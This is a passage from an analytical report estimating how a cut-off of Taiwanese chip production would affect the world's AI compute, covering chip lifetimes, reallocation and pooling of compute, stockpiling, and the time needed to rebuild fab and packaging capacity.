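On these figures, about 62 per cent of the stock at the end of 2026 is less than a year old. Epoch AI's sales records suggest that another 25 per cent dates from 2025, 10 per cent from 2024 and only 3 per cent from earlier years. Few chips would therefore be near the end of their lives when a halt began, so running old chips longer would add very little compute at first.

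Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They rent chips to other companies, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as the systems that choose advertisements and posts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not determine which of these uses takes the most compute.

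### How long chips last

AI chips generally last several years, but experts disagree about exactly how long. This is partly because they mix up three events: a chip breaks, its owner's accountants write off its value, or a newer chip makes it too expensive to run.

Meta published some of the few detailed figures on breakdowns after training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Faults in the processors or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 8 per cent a year. The true rate was probably lower, because a restart or repair fixes some faults, but those chips were fairly new, and older ones may fail more often.

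Accounting depreciation is a poor guide to how long chips will work, because a chip can still train a model after its value in the accounts has fallen to zero. In 2025 the large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five to six years. Critics who want a shorter period are mostly arguing about how much profit the companies should report.

Owners also retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity and space. Leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. Epoch AI also found that, for the median leading chip, the last frontier model trained on it came out 3.9 years after the chip did. This measures how long chips stay competitive for training frontier models, and most do other work afterwards.

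A halt would remove most of the reason for this kind of retirement. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips, so running one H100 for a year takes about 12,300 kilowatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs roughly $1,000. The chip itself costs about $25,000, and its resale value would rise in a shortage, so few owners would switch it off to save on electricity. Data centres finished during the halt would also have power and space but no new chips to fill them.

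The market in 2026 already shows how a shortage keeps older chips in use. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip for an hour had risen by about 30 per cent. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI opened in 2024, and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year.

### What would remain after one, two and four years

The table starts with 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, with no later additions. The six-year life is illustrative and roughly matches the accounting figures. Losses in the 10 per cent row are slightly higher than Meta's would have been if every fault had permanently disabled a chip.

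| Assumption | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chip lasts exactly six years | 53 million | 53 million | 46 million |
| 5 per cent fail each year | 50 million | 48 million | 43 million |
| 10 per cent fail each year | 48 million | 43 million | 35 million |
| No halt, and the stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 133 million | 331 million | 2,070 million |

Even if 10 per cent of chips failed each year, two thirds of the stock would still work after four years. But that would be less than 2 per cent of what developers would have had if growth had continued at 2.5-fold a year. Growth will probably slow before 2030, which would make the gap smaller. The assumed failure rate matters little for a halt of one or two years but more for a long one, especially if most chips last only about four years.

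A fixed stock of chips also keeps doing new work. If the stock had always grown 2.5-fold a year, the frozen stock would need only about 13 months after the halt to perform as many operations as all AI chips had performed before it. Developers could use those operations for more experiments and longer training runs, but they would lose the steady increase in how much they can do each month.

### Moving chips from customers to research

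Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following median estimates for December 2025, which cover research, training and serving users.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million |

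The five together used about 6.1 million of the roughly 16 million then running, or 38 per cent. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving its roughly one billion users and research and development, which includes training. A larger share had gone to research in 2024. Most of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI has found the same pattern at other laboratories.

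With its compute split evenly between research and serving users, OpenAI would double its research compute if it stopped serving users altogether. Its total compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so a doubling equals about six months of growth at that rate. The next table extends this calculation to more drastic steps, using the December 2025 figures and assuming that other developers' chips would be as useful to OpenAI as its own.

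| Step | Research compute multiplied by | Equivalent growth at fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Move half the serving chips to research | 1.5 | 3.5 months |
| Move all the serving chips to research | 2 | 6 months |
| Rent enough to double total compute, and use all the rented chips for research | 3 | 9.5 months |
| Pool all five developers' chips and use half for research | 3.5 | 11 months |
| Pool all five developers' chips and use all for research | 7 | 17 months |
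| Take every running AI chip in the world for research | 18 | 25 months |

Each gain happens only once. A company that stopped serving customers in the first month of a two-year halt would have no more chips to reassign in the second year.

#### The cost of turning customers away

Revenue from customers helps pay for the chips. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In May, Epoch AI reported that the company's annualized revenue had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in a single quarter. A developer that stopped serving users would lose that income while still owing rent on its data centres, so it would need a government or very patient investors to cover the bill.

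Moving only some of the chips to research would cost less. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. During a halt, developers could therefore raise prices sharply and might earn as much as before from fewer chips. That would make the first few months of extra research compute fairly cheap, but at higher prices, each further chip moved to research would mean more lost revenue.

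A developer doesn't always control the chips that run its models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that counting this compute would raise OpenAI's total by about 25 per cent. OpenAI gets a share of the revenue but doesn't control these chips, so it couldn't simply move them to research.

Serving users and doing research have also become harder to separate. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. These agents run on the same kind of compute that serves paying customers. A halt in chip supply would therefore force developers to ration their own researchers' use of AI as well as computing time for experiments.

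#### Larger training runs without more chips

A developer could also train a larger model with the research compute it already has. If final training runs take a fifth of that compute and experiments take the rest, moving half of the experiment chips to final runs would triple the compute for those runs. The developer could also train for longer, which is more attractive when no better chips are about to arrive.

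Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another one to two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly than before, by giving training a larger share of that compute. If total compute stopped growing, they could not keep this up for as long, and they have probably shifted some compute to training since the estimate. The shift would also leave less compute for experiments, so developers would find fewer better methods, which they would need more if their stock of chips were fixed.

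### Pooling chips across companies

Companies already rent chips from their rivals, as Anthropic does from SpaceX, which now owns xAI. More such deals would let the richest developers outbid smaller AI companies, image and video services, and other users. Much of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading laboratories, so one of them could plausibly double its compute. If all five tried, they would need about three quarters of the compute in operation and would mostly be bidding against each other.

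Epoch AI gives a simple illustration of how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep increasing their share of the world's compute with normal chip supply. If they start with 20 per cent together and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples, they reach about 80 per cent within five years. If the world's stock stopped growing, the same fourfold growth would take them from 20 to 80 per cent in one year.

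Pooling chips could bring forward an AI milestone that depends on the leading company, even though it wouldn't increase the world's compute. In the forum simulation of an invasion of Taiwan, pooling multiplied the fictional developer's compute by 2.5. Based on the December 2025 figures, merging all five laboratories' chips could give OpenAI 3.5 times its own compute. Such a merger would probably need government pressure, and companies would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's chips. Anthropic already uses all three, so adapting the software is difficult but possible.

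The companies that own the chips might also prefer to keep them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, which would protect it during a short halt in chip supply. But as contracts ended, owners such as Google or Microsoft could give the chips to their own AI labs or charge far more for them.

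### Getting more from each chip

Better methods could free some of the chips that serve users for research. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore ran about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If efficiency improved at the same rate during one year of a halt, a developer could serve the same demand with 57 per cent of its serving chips. A company that divided its compute evenly between research and serving users could then increase its research compute by about 43 per cent.

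That is probably too optimistic. Some of the improvement likely came from newer chips, with faster memory and better connections, and that part would end when deliveries stopped. Demand would also change.

Developers can gain little more speed from their chips by using fewer bits for each number. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but AI companies have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. According to Epoch AI, they had captured most of the easy gains by 2025.

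### Limits on using the whole stock

The chips are spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI compute in September 2026, or about 0.5 per cent each on average. SpaceX's target for the largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, was around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, less than 3 per cent of the stock at the end of 2026.

This matters little for serving users or for small experiments, which developers can divide among sites. It matters more for a single large training run, because the chips constantly exchange results and sit idle when connections are slow. Owners could move chips to one of the data centres that would otherwise stand empty, but would lose computing time during the move. The multipliers in the table above therefore apply better to research as a whole than to the largest model a company could train.

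Repairs would also become harder. A server needs circuit boards, power supplies, cooling parts and network switches, and Taiwanese companies make many of them. A missing part can leave several working AI chips idle, so losses could match the 10 per cent row in the earlier table even if only 5 per cent of the chips themselves failed each year. Owners could take parts from broken machines or buy spares in advance, and some Taiwanese suppliers have factories elsewhere. The newest servers would be the hardest to repair, because there would be few broken machines of the same type to take parts from.

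In a war, armed forces would want compute for intelligence, cyber operations and planning. The American government can use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. If it took a tenth of a developer's compute, the developer would lose about four weeks of growth, at a rate of fourfold a year. If it took half, the developer would lose six months, which is as much as it would gain by cutting off its customers.

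## Would stockpiling chips in advance soften the shock?

The stockpiles that exist in late 2026 would soften the loss of Taiwan's chips for weeks, or a few months at most. Huawei used hoarded memory and processor dies to keep making AI chips for about two years. But Chinese buyers had two advantages that a company preparing for a war over Taiwan today lacks. They knew roughly when the United States would cut them off, and some of their suppliers had goods to spare.

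Companies can store finished AI chips, components such as HBM and unpackaged processor dies, or the tools and materials that factories use. They can put finished chips to use soon after a halt begins, but these chips lose value quickly. Components are cheaper to hold, but they are useless if no one can package them. Tools and materials provide no compute at first, but they help a chip industry keep producing or expand.

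### What Chinese companies bought before export controls

American export controls have repeatedly given Chinese companies reasons to buy early. In August 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Baidu and Other Chinese Companies Stockpile Samsung Electronics HBM* reported that China had accounted for about 30 per cent of Samsung's sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the first half of that year. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks between those dates, out of some 13 million that China obtained from all suppliers. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values the 7 million at more than $1 billion.

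Huawei also got more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo.

Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two dies with about eight memory stacks, so the stockpiled dies were enough for about 1.45 million chips and the memory for a similar number, about 1.6 million. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips of all types in 2024 and expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025. TrendForce reported that sources gave CSIS a lower figure for the memory, saying Huawei itself thought it had enough for one year of production.

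By September 2025 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make enough dies to replace TSMC's, but China had no comparable source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of the year. They forecast that Huawei would then make only 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026, compared with more than 5 million if it had enough memory.

Chinese companies have had less success in storing finished chips. In early 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia to deliver about a million H20s, a weakened chip designed for the Chinese market, by the end of May, according to KrASIA. This was roughly a year's supply. The US government began requiring export licences in April, before Nvidia had delivered them all. KrASIA puts the H20 at about a tenth of an H100's power for training, so the full order would have equalled only about 100,000 H100s.

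Purchases of chipmaking tools are harder to interpret because China has been building many new fabs, so much of the equipment it imported probably went straight into use. Cao reported that China's imports of these tools rose by nearly 80 per cent in October 2023 from a year earlier, to $4.3 billion, as companies bought ahead of new controls. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* puts that year's imports at a record $51.1 billion. Patel and colleagues describe a clearer case of stockpiling, in which the memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had not happened by the time they wrote. They also found that Japan and the Netherlands often follow new American controls about six months late, or not at all, which gives Chinese buyers time to place rush orders.

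These cases probably overstate what companies could do before a war. The US government publishes the date an export control takes effect, but China might blockade Taiwan without warning. Samsung also had memory to sell because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chip designers. If a war over Taiwan seemed close, AI companies everywhere would try to buy chips at once, from factories already running at full capacity.

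### What American companies and governments hold

Nvidia had $32 billion of inventory at the end of July 2026, according to its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the following quarter, with a gross margin of 74.8 per cent, so the goods it sold cost about $29 billion. The inventory was enough for a little over three months of sales.

But Nvidia held this inventory for the launch of Vera Rubin, not as an emergency reserve. Inventory normally includes unfinished goods, and some of Nvidia's was probably in Taiwan, where a blockade would trap it.

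Nvidia has done much more to reserve future production. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Nvidia's supply-related commitments had risen from $50.3 billion to $95.2 billion in one quarter. By November they were about $390 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia has also agreed with Taiwan's Kinsus and South Korea's Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the small boards on which finished chips sit. Such contracts help Nvidia compete for scarce parts in an ordinary shortage, but they would not provide chips if TSMC stopped work.

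Cloud companies also order years ahead. Amazon is adding 2 million Nvidia processors between mid-2026 and mid-2028, but if a war began, any that TSMC had not yet made might never arrive.

American proposals for a national chip reserve have mostly concerned the many kinds of chips that industry uses, not AI chips. During the shortage after the Covid-19 pandemic, a Commerce Department survey found that manufacturers had five days' supply of the chips they needed, down from about forty days three years earlier. The National Interest's *Taking Stock of Semiconductors* compared this problem to the one the country's oil reserve is meant to solve. In 2023 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, objected that American industry uses far too many different chips to store them like oil, though it thought a smaller "smart" reserve deserved study. Newkirk (2025), in *An “Open Foundational”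 Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group*, proposed a common design standard and joint purchasing as a way to build such a reserve.

The variety of chips would be less of a problem for an AI reserve, because a few designs provide most of the world's AI compute. The main difficulty is that AI chips become outdated much faster than the simple chips in a car.

The US government has put more effort into moving chip production to the US than into stockpiling them. It has taken a 10 per cent stake in Intel and told companies to buy half their chips from American fabs or face 100 per cent tariffs, TechSpot reported.

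A reserve would also have to contain the components that a war would cut off. China could use stockpiled memory and dies because it could package them at home. American companies would gain little from storing HBM alone, since South Korea would probably still be making it and the shortage would be of TSMC's processors and packaging. Storing TSMC's dies outside Taiwan would help more, but only if packaging lines outside Taiwan could finish them.

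Taiwan's most important stockpile is fuel. Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (July 2026) reported that the economy ministry had dismissed a warning from Intel's former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, that an energy cut-off could devastate the world economy. If China turned back fuel ships but let chips leave, each extra week of stored fuel could keep the fabs supplying the world for another week. Stored fuel would not maintain that supply in a full blockade, because the chips could not leave the island.

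### Why idle chips make an expensive reserve

A stored chip computes nothing and loses value as newer chips come out. If performance per dollar rises 40 per cent a year, the same money buys 1.96 times as much compute after two years (1.4 × 1.4). A company that buys chips today and stores them for two years therefore gets about half the compute it could have had by waiting to buy.

A reserve equal to six months of Nvidia's data-centre sales would cost about $215 billion at the company's latest quarterly rate. A year later, the same compute would cost about $154 billion, so the owner would have lost about $61 billion, not counting interest, storage or the value of using the chips in the meantime.

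To justify that loss, the chips must rise sharply in value if there is a war. If a company stores $100 of chips for a year and there is no war, they end up worth about $71. For the company to break even, the chips would have to be worth about $640 in a war if the yearly risk of war is 5 per cent, or about $360 if it is 10 per cent.

The Chinese market gives a rough idea of how far prices might rise. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). If prices tripled in a war, the gain would not quite cover the cost of a reserve, even if the risk of war were 10 per cent. But a worldwide halt in chip supply would probably raise prices further, and a government might value the compute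 at more than the market price.

The 40 per cent rate is uncertain. Nvidia says Vera Rubin cuts the cost of AI output 35-fold compared with its previous system, but that figure comes from the company selling it. On the other hand, memory has become so expensive that Nvidia is raising its prices for 2027, which gives owners more reason to keep older chips.

Owners of finished chips also face the risk that rules will change. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in 2025 after new American rules left it with H20s it could not ship to China, according to Fortune (2025). It had expected to lose $5.5 billion but saved about $1 billion by reusing some of the materials. This is a reason to store components rather than finished chips where possible, since a company can decide later what to make from them.

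Buying chips early and installing them immediately avoids most of the waste, because they can start earning money or training models right away. They then become part of the installed stock. But this requires power and buildings to be ready early too. A million H100s need about 1.4 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment, though newer chips need less power for the same compute.

### Is supply too tight for hoarding?

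Chip supply in 2026 is too tight for most American companies to stockpile on a large scale. In August, Nvidia said its compute was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". It expected revenue to grow about 70 per cent in the year to January 2028, although customers' forecasts implied that revenue could double. Nvidia expected supply to remain a bottleneck throughout that period.

A rich company could still outbid others for chips and store them. But when factories are already making as many chips as they can, each stored chip is one that someone else can't install. Stockpiling would then change who has compute during a war without increasing the total, and it would leave the world with less working compute until the war began.

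The largest known pile of idle AI chips is the result of import restrictions, not a reserve against a supply shock. AsiaOne reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. Chinese technology companies want the chips, but the government is reluctant to depend more on American chips.

Some Chinese companies are instead trying to reserve Nvidia computing capacity in data centres abroad, fearing that the United States will restrict such rentals, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Renting lets them use the chips, but it is a poor substitute for a stockpile because the American government can order the data centre to cut off a customer.

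### How stockpiling changes a forecast

#### A buffer at the start

The formula for converting a shortfall into a delay also gives the growth that a reserve would replace. For an installed stock S, a reserve R and a yearly growth factor g:

months of growth replaced = 12 × log(1 + R/S) / log g

The table uses a stock of 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and growth of 2.5-fold a year. It assumes the reserve is in addition to that stock.

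| Reserve | H100-equivalents | Growth replaced |
|---|---|---|
| H200s stored in Hong Kong | 0.6 million | Less than a week |
| One quarter's supply at the late-2026 rate | 11 million | 2.5 months |
| As many chips as the industry sold in 2026 | 33 million | 6 months |

A stockpile equal to a full year's chip sales would replace only six months of growth, because developers had expected far more chips the next year. A smaller reserve can matter more to a single country. If China has about a tenth of the world's AI compute, the H200s in Hong Kong would give it about six weeks of growth.

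When factories are at their limit, stockpiling doesn't add to the total number of chips, so a forecaster should add little or nothing for a reserve of finished chips in today's market. An estimate that counts all chips sold already includes those awaiting installation, so they aren't an extra reserve either.

Even a large reserve has less effect once deliveries resume. Suppose a two-year halt ends and supply continues from where it stopped. During the halt, a reserve of 11 million chips would put compute 2.5 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Two years after the halt, that lead would shrink to about two weeks because the reserve would be a small part of total compute. A stockpile of chipmaking tools could have a longer-lasting effect if it let new fabs open earlier.

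#### An inflated trend

Early buying can make demand seem to grow faster than it does. Suppose companies' need for compute grows 2.5-fold a year, from 100 units in the first year to 250 in the second and 625 in the third. If they fear a cut-off and buy a fifth of the third year's chips in the second, sales are 100, 375 and 500. A forecaster looking only at the first two years would see 3.75-fold growth and project sales of about 1,400 for the third.

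Orders can be an even less reliable guide than sales to how much compute China will soon have. Chinese companies ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. In its previous financial year, Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter. But Nvidia could not deliver many of the H20s before the rules changed.

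A company drawing down a stockpile can also appear to be expanding its capacity. By Patel and colleagues' figures, Huawei's chip shipments grew 1.6-fold between 2024 and 2025, but they depended on stockpiled foreign memory that Huawei could not replace. Extending that trend would have predicted about 1.3 million chips in 2026, more than four times what Patel and colleagues forecast.

Stockpiling probably distorts worldwide figures for AI chip sales much less, because China takes a small share of the chips and most buyers elsewhere install theirs as soon as they can. The risk of distortion is greater in forecasts for a single country or company.

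#### A dip without a war

If the cut-off never comes, companies use up their stockpiles and buy fewer chips than usual. In the example with 625 units of demand in the third year, sales would grow only 1.33-fold that year, while demand would still grow 2.5-fold. A forecaster could easily mistake the slowdown for a collapse in AI investment, but compute in use need not fall if companies take the missing chips from storage.

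Makers of chipmaking tools have experienced some of this. In January 2026, ASML described its recent cycle as abnormally high and expected China's share of its revenue to fall to about 20 per cent that year, Tom's Hardware reported. Tokyo Electron, which had earned more than 40 per cent of its revenue from China, expected that share to fall to about 35 per cent. Nvidia's H20 sales fell to about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift, but this is weaker evidence because politics and Chinese competition had also discouraged buyers.

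### Does stockpiling make war more likely?

A large American chip reserve, like new fabs in Arizona, would make Taiwan's fabs a less tempting target for China but give the United States less reason to defend the island. The reserves that are feasible today are too small to have much effect on the risk of war.

Stockpiling by China might reduce the harm it would suffer from going to war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Winning the Next Phase of the Chip War* argues that if America came to depend on Chinese factories for older chips, China would gain leverage that could encourage it to start a war over Taiwan. By the same reasoning, China might have less to fear from losing TSMC if it had its own chips and a stockpile of foreign parts.

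The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chipmakers, including TSMC, for their advanced chips. It takes this as a sign that Taiwan's fabs are not the main reason China's leaders want the island. That seems right, but the proposal would also remove one of China's economic reasons to keep those fabs running.

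A sudden rise in Chinese chip purchases is only weak evidence of a coming war, because companies also buy early when they expect new export controls. Suppose China stockpiled chips heavily in 90 per cent of years just before a war and in half of all other years. A surge would then raise the estimated chance of war from 4 per cent to about 7 per cent. Unusual purchases of fuel or food would be stronger evidence, because fear of American chip controls would not explain them.

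## How long would it take to replace the lost production?

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, the rest of the world would probably need three to five years to match Taiwan's prewar output of AI chips. If a blockade ended with the fabs intact, deliveries could recover in four to eighteen months, depending mainly on how long the fabs had stood idle. Published estimates vary from 20 months to 15 years, largely because they measure different things.

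### Where 20 months and 15 years come from

Both figures appear in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, which cites a report for the estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC but doesn't explain what catching up means. Twenty months may even be too long for developing a comparable manufacturing process. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre chips on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while TSMC's first was due in the third quarter. However, these labels are partly marketing, and a process also has to produce few defects. Matching TSMC's output would probably take longer than 20 months, since a new fab usually takes longer than that to build.

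The 15 years come from a 2022 discussion among chip-policy specialists. The post quotes a prediction from it that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels". The specialists were assuming the loss of Taiwan's entire chip industry, including its makers of specialised materials. They also assumed that TSMC's engineers would be unavailable, so whoever ran the new fabs would have to relearn much of what TSMC knew. One of them thought new fabs would take at least a few years to build and would still leave the world a decade behind.

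A reader of the post fairly objected that the prediction predates much of the American effort to build fabs. The bigger problem for an AI timeline is that the prediction covers all microprocessors, and AI chips used only about an eighth of leading-edge wafers in 2025. Total production could therefore stay low for a decade while AI chip production recovered much sooner, provided AI companies could outbid other buyers.

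A third estimate concerns damage to one site. Tom's Hardware reports that a researcher at the bureau that runs Taiwan's Hsinchu Science Park thought a single missile could halt iPhone production for about three years. TSMC has six major fabs in the park.

### What already exists outside Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona site is the most useful replacement because it uses the same processes as the fabs in Taiwan. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) described the status of the first four fabs in July. TSMC started work on a fifth on 4 December, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

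| Arizona fab | Progress | Start of volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometre chips and increasing output | Already started |
| Second | Tools due from late 2026 | Second half of 2027, at 3 nanometres |
| Third | Tools due in September 2027 | Probably 2028 |
| Fourth | Site preparation | Probably 2029 or later |
| Fifth | Construction just begun | No public date |

The date for the third fab assumes that it will take as long as the second to go from receiving tools to making chips. Plans beyond the third fab are less definite. James (2026), in *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*, reported that TSMC had promised at least four more fabs plus packaging plants, bringing its US commitment to $265 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) puts the eventual number of fabs at anywhere from six to more than ten.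 TSMC's working fab in Japan makes older kinds of chips and could not produce current AI processors.

TSMC's first Arizona fab is already large enough to supply a substantial share of the wafers needed for AI chips. TSMC originally planned for it to make about 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million leading-edge wafers for 2025's chips, of which the four big AI chip designers would have used about 400,000. If the supply of AI compute grew 2.5-fold in 2026 while each chip became 1.35 times better, AI chips needed roughly 740,000 wafers that year. The fab could make almost a third of those if it made nothing else. Its 4-nanometre process could produce Nvidia's Blackwell but not the newer Vera Rubin, which mostly needs 3-nanometre wafers.

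Estimates for Samsung and Intel are rougher. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, measures chip production by the power of the data centres it could fill. In a March 2026 interview, he said the two companies might together supply 10 or 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year by the end of the decade if Taiwan's fabs were gone. He called that amount "nothing" and expects hundreds of gigawatts a year if the fabs keep running.

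The replacement supply looks less hopeless when compared with Taiwan's current production. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and a large amount of memory. Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its target for 3-nanometre capacity to 165,000 wafers a month. If all of that capacity went into Rubin chips, it would supply 36 gigawatts a year. Samsung and Intel's 10 to 20 gigawatts would be 28 to 56 per cent of that.

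Patel's figure also leaves out Arizona. If four fabs there each made 20,000 suitable wafers a month by 2030, they would add about 16 gigawatts. The three companies could then supply 26 to 36 gigawatts from outside Taiwan, close to what TSMC's 3-nanometre lines could supply at their current target. This is the main reason to expect a return to pre-war output in around four years. That output would still be far below what forecasters expect for 2030, so compute would remain well behind its pre-war trajectory.

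### Moving a chip to another manufacturer

Nvidia would have to adapt its designs before Samsung or Intel could make them. Designing a chip for a new process takes more than a year, according to Patel. Production and packaging would then take at least four more months, so the first chips would probably arrive about a year and a half after a company decided to switch manufacturers. Fixing early faults could add several months.

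Samsung already makes a specialised AI processor for Nvidia, and Elon Musk has ordered chips for robots from Samsung's Texas fab. Patel thinks Musk did so partly because he considers the risk to Taiwan huge. Expanding production of these chips would be quicker than starting from scratch, although neither is a direct substitute for Nvidia's main chips.

TSMC could move a design from Taiwan to Arizona with much less work than it would take to move it to Samsung or Intel. Most replacement processors would therefore come from Arizona during the first 18 months, and Samsung and Intel would begin contributing only after that.

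### Building and equipping new fabs

Epoch AI estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years, including permits and the time needed to reach high output. Construction alone takes two to three years, according to Patel. American fabs took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020. Environmental reviews, where the law required them, averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expects them to cause less delay under the current government.

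TSMC's Arizona project fits the longer estimate, since the company announced it in 2020 and the first fab was still increasing its output in mid-2026. TSMC expects to move much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it was planning another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with production to begin in the first half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026). A year and a half is very quick, even if TSMC had prepared the site in advance.

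Some of that speed comes from the suppliers clustered around its Taiwanese fabs, and a war would remove those suppliers too. Wccftech's *Big Tech Now Sees Relying Solely on Taiwan For Their Chip Needs* says that building a similar network in Arizona could take years, if not decades.

Governments would probably treat the loss of Taiwan as an emergency. They could waive permits, pay for several fabs at once and order contractors to work around the clock. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was more typical. Fabs are harder to rush than data centres, but saving a year seems plausible. Fabs already under construction would help more, because their buildings will be finished first and companies could fill them with tools meant for other sites.

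#### Enough lithography machines?

ASML would need roughly two years to build as many EUV machines as a war over Taiwan at the end of 2026 might remove. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 of the machines in early 2026, and that ASML would make about 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, put TSMC's share of ASML's machines at half. If that is also true of EUV machines, and nearly all of TSMC's are in Taiwan, the war would remove about 160 to 185 of them.

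Without a war, chipmakers would have about 700 EUV lithography machines at the end of 2030. Losing Taiwan's would leave around 530, only a quarter fewer, because most of the 700 haven't been built yet. Patel also calculates that three and a half machines are enough to supply a gigawatt of AI chips a year, so Samsung and Intel would need at most 70 for the 20 gigawatts he thinks they might produce. He must therefore be assuming that a shortage of finished fabs and skilled staff, not of EUV machines, would keep production that low.

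This calculation assumes that ASML keeps delivering. Its machines contain chips made in Taiwan, though Patel says these are not very advanced. ASML could perhaps buy replacements or redesign circuit boards, but a missing part worth a few dollars could hold up a machine that costs over $300 million. Shipping each machine from the Netherlands, reassembling it and testing it also takes many months.

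### Packaging outside Taiwan

For the first year or two, packaging would probably limit replacement production more than processor manufacturing would. Continuum Economics notes that dies made in Arizona have so far gone back to Taiwan for packaging. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast that worldwide capacity for CoWoS and similar packaging would reach 1.3 million wafers in 2026, with 28 per cent of it, about 364,000 wafers, being "CoWoS-like". The suppliers expanding CoWoS-like capacity include America's Amkor and China's SJ Semiconductor. Some of this capacity belongs to Taiwanese companies, so less than 364,000 wafers' worth would be left after a war.

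According to Zeng, TSMC has since set a target of 125,000 CoWoS wafers a month, or 1.5 million a year. Even if all 364,000 wafers of similar capacity survived, they would be less than a quarter of that target.

Intel is the best alternative for packaging. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* points out that a large cloud company can use Intel's packaging without having Intel make the processor. Intel could therefore package dies made in Arizona, although engineers would first have to adapt the chip and test the result.

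Packaging is quicker to expand than wafer production. Patel describes it as much simpler, with shorter lead times, and TSMC raised its CoWoS capacity more than fourfold in two years. Other companies, starting with fewer experienced staff, might take two to three years to do the same. A forecaster should probably assume that AI chip supply falls by more than 90% in the first year after the fabs are lost, even though Arizona alone could make almost a third of the processors.

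### Could AI outbid phones and computers?

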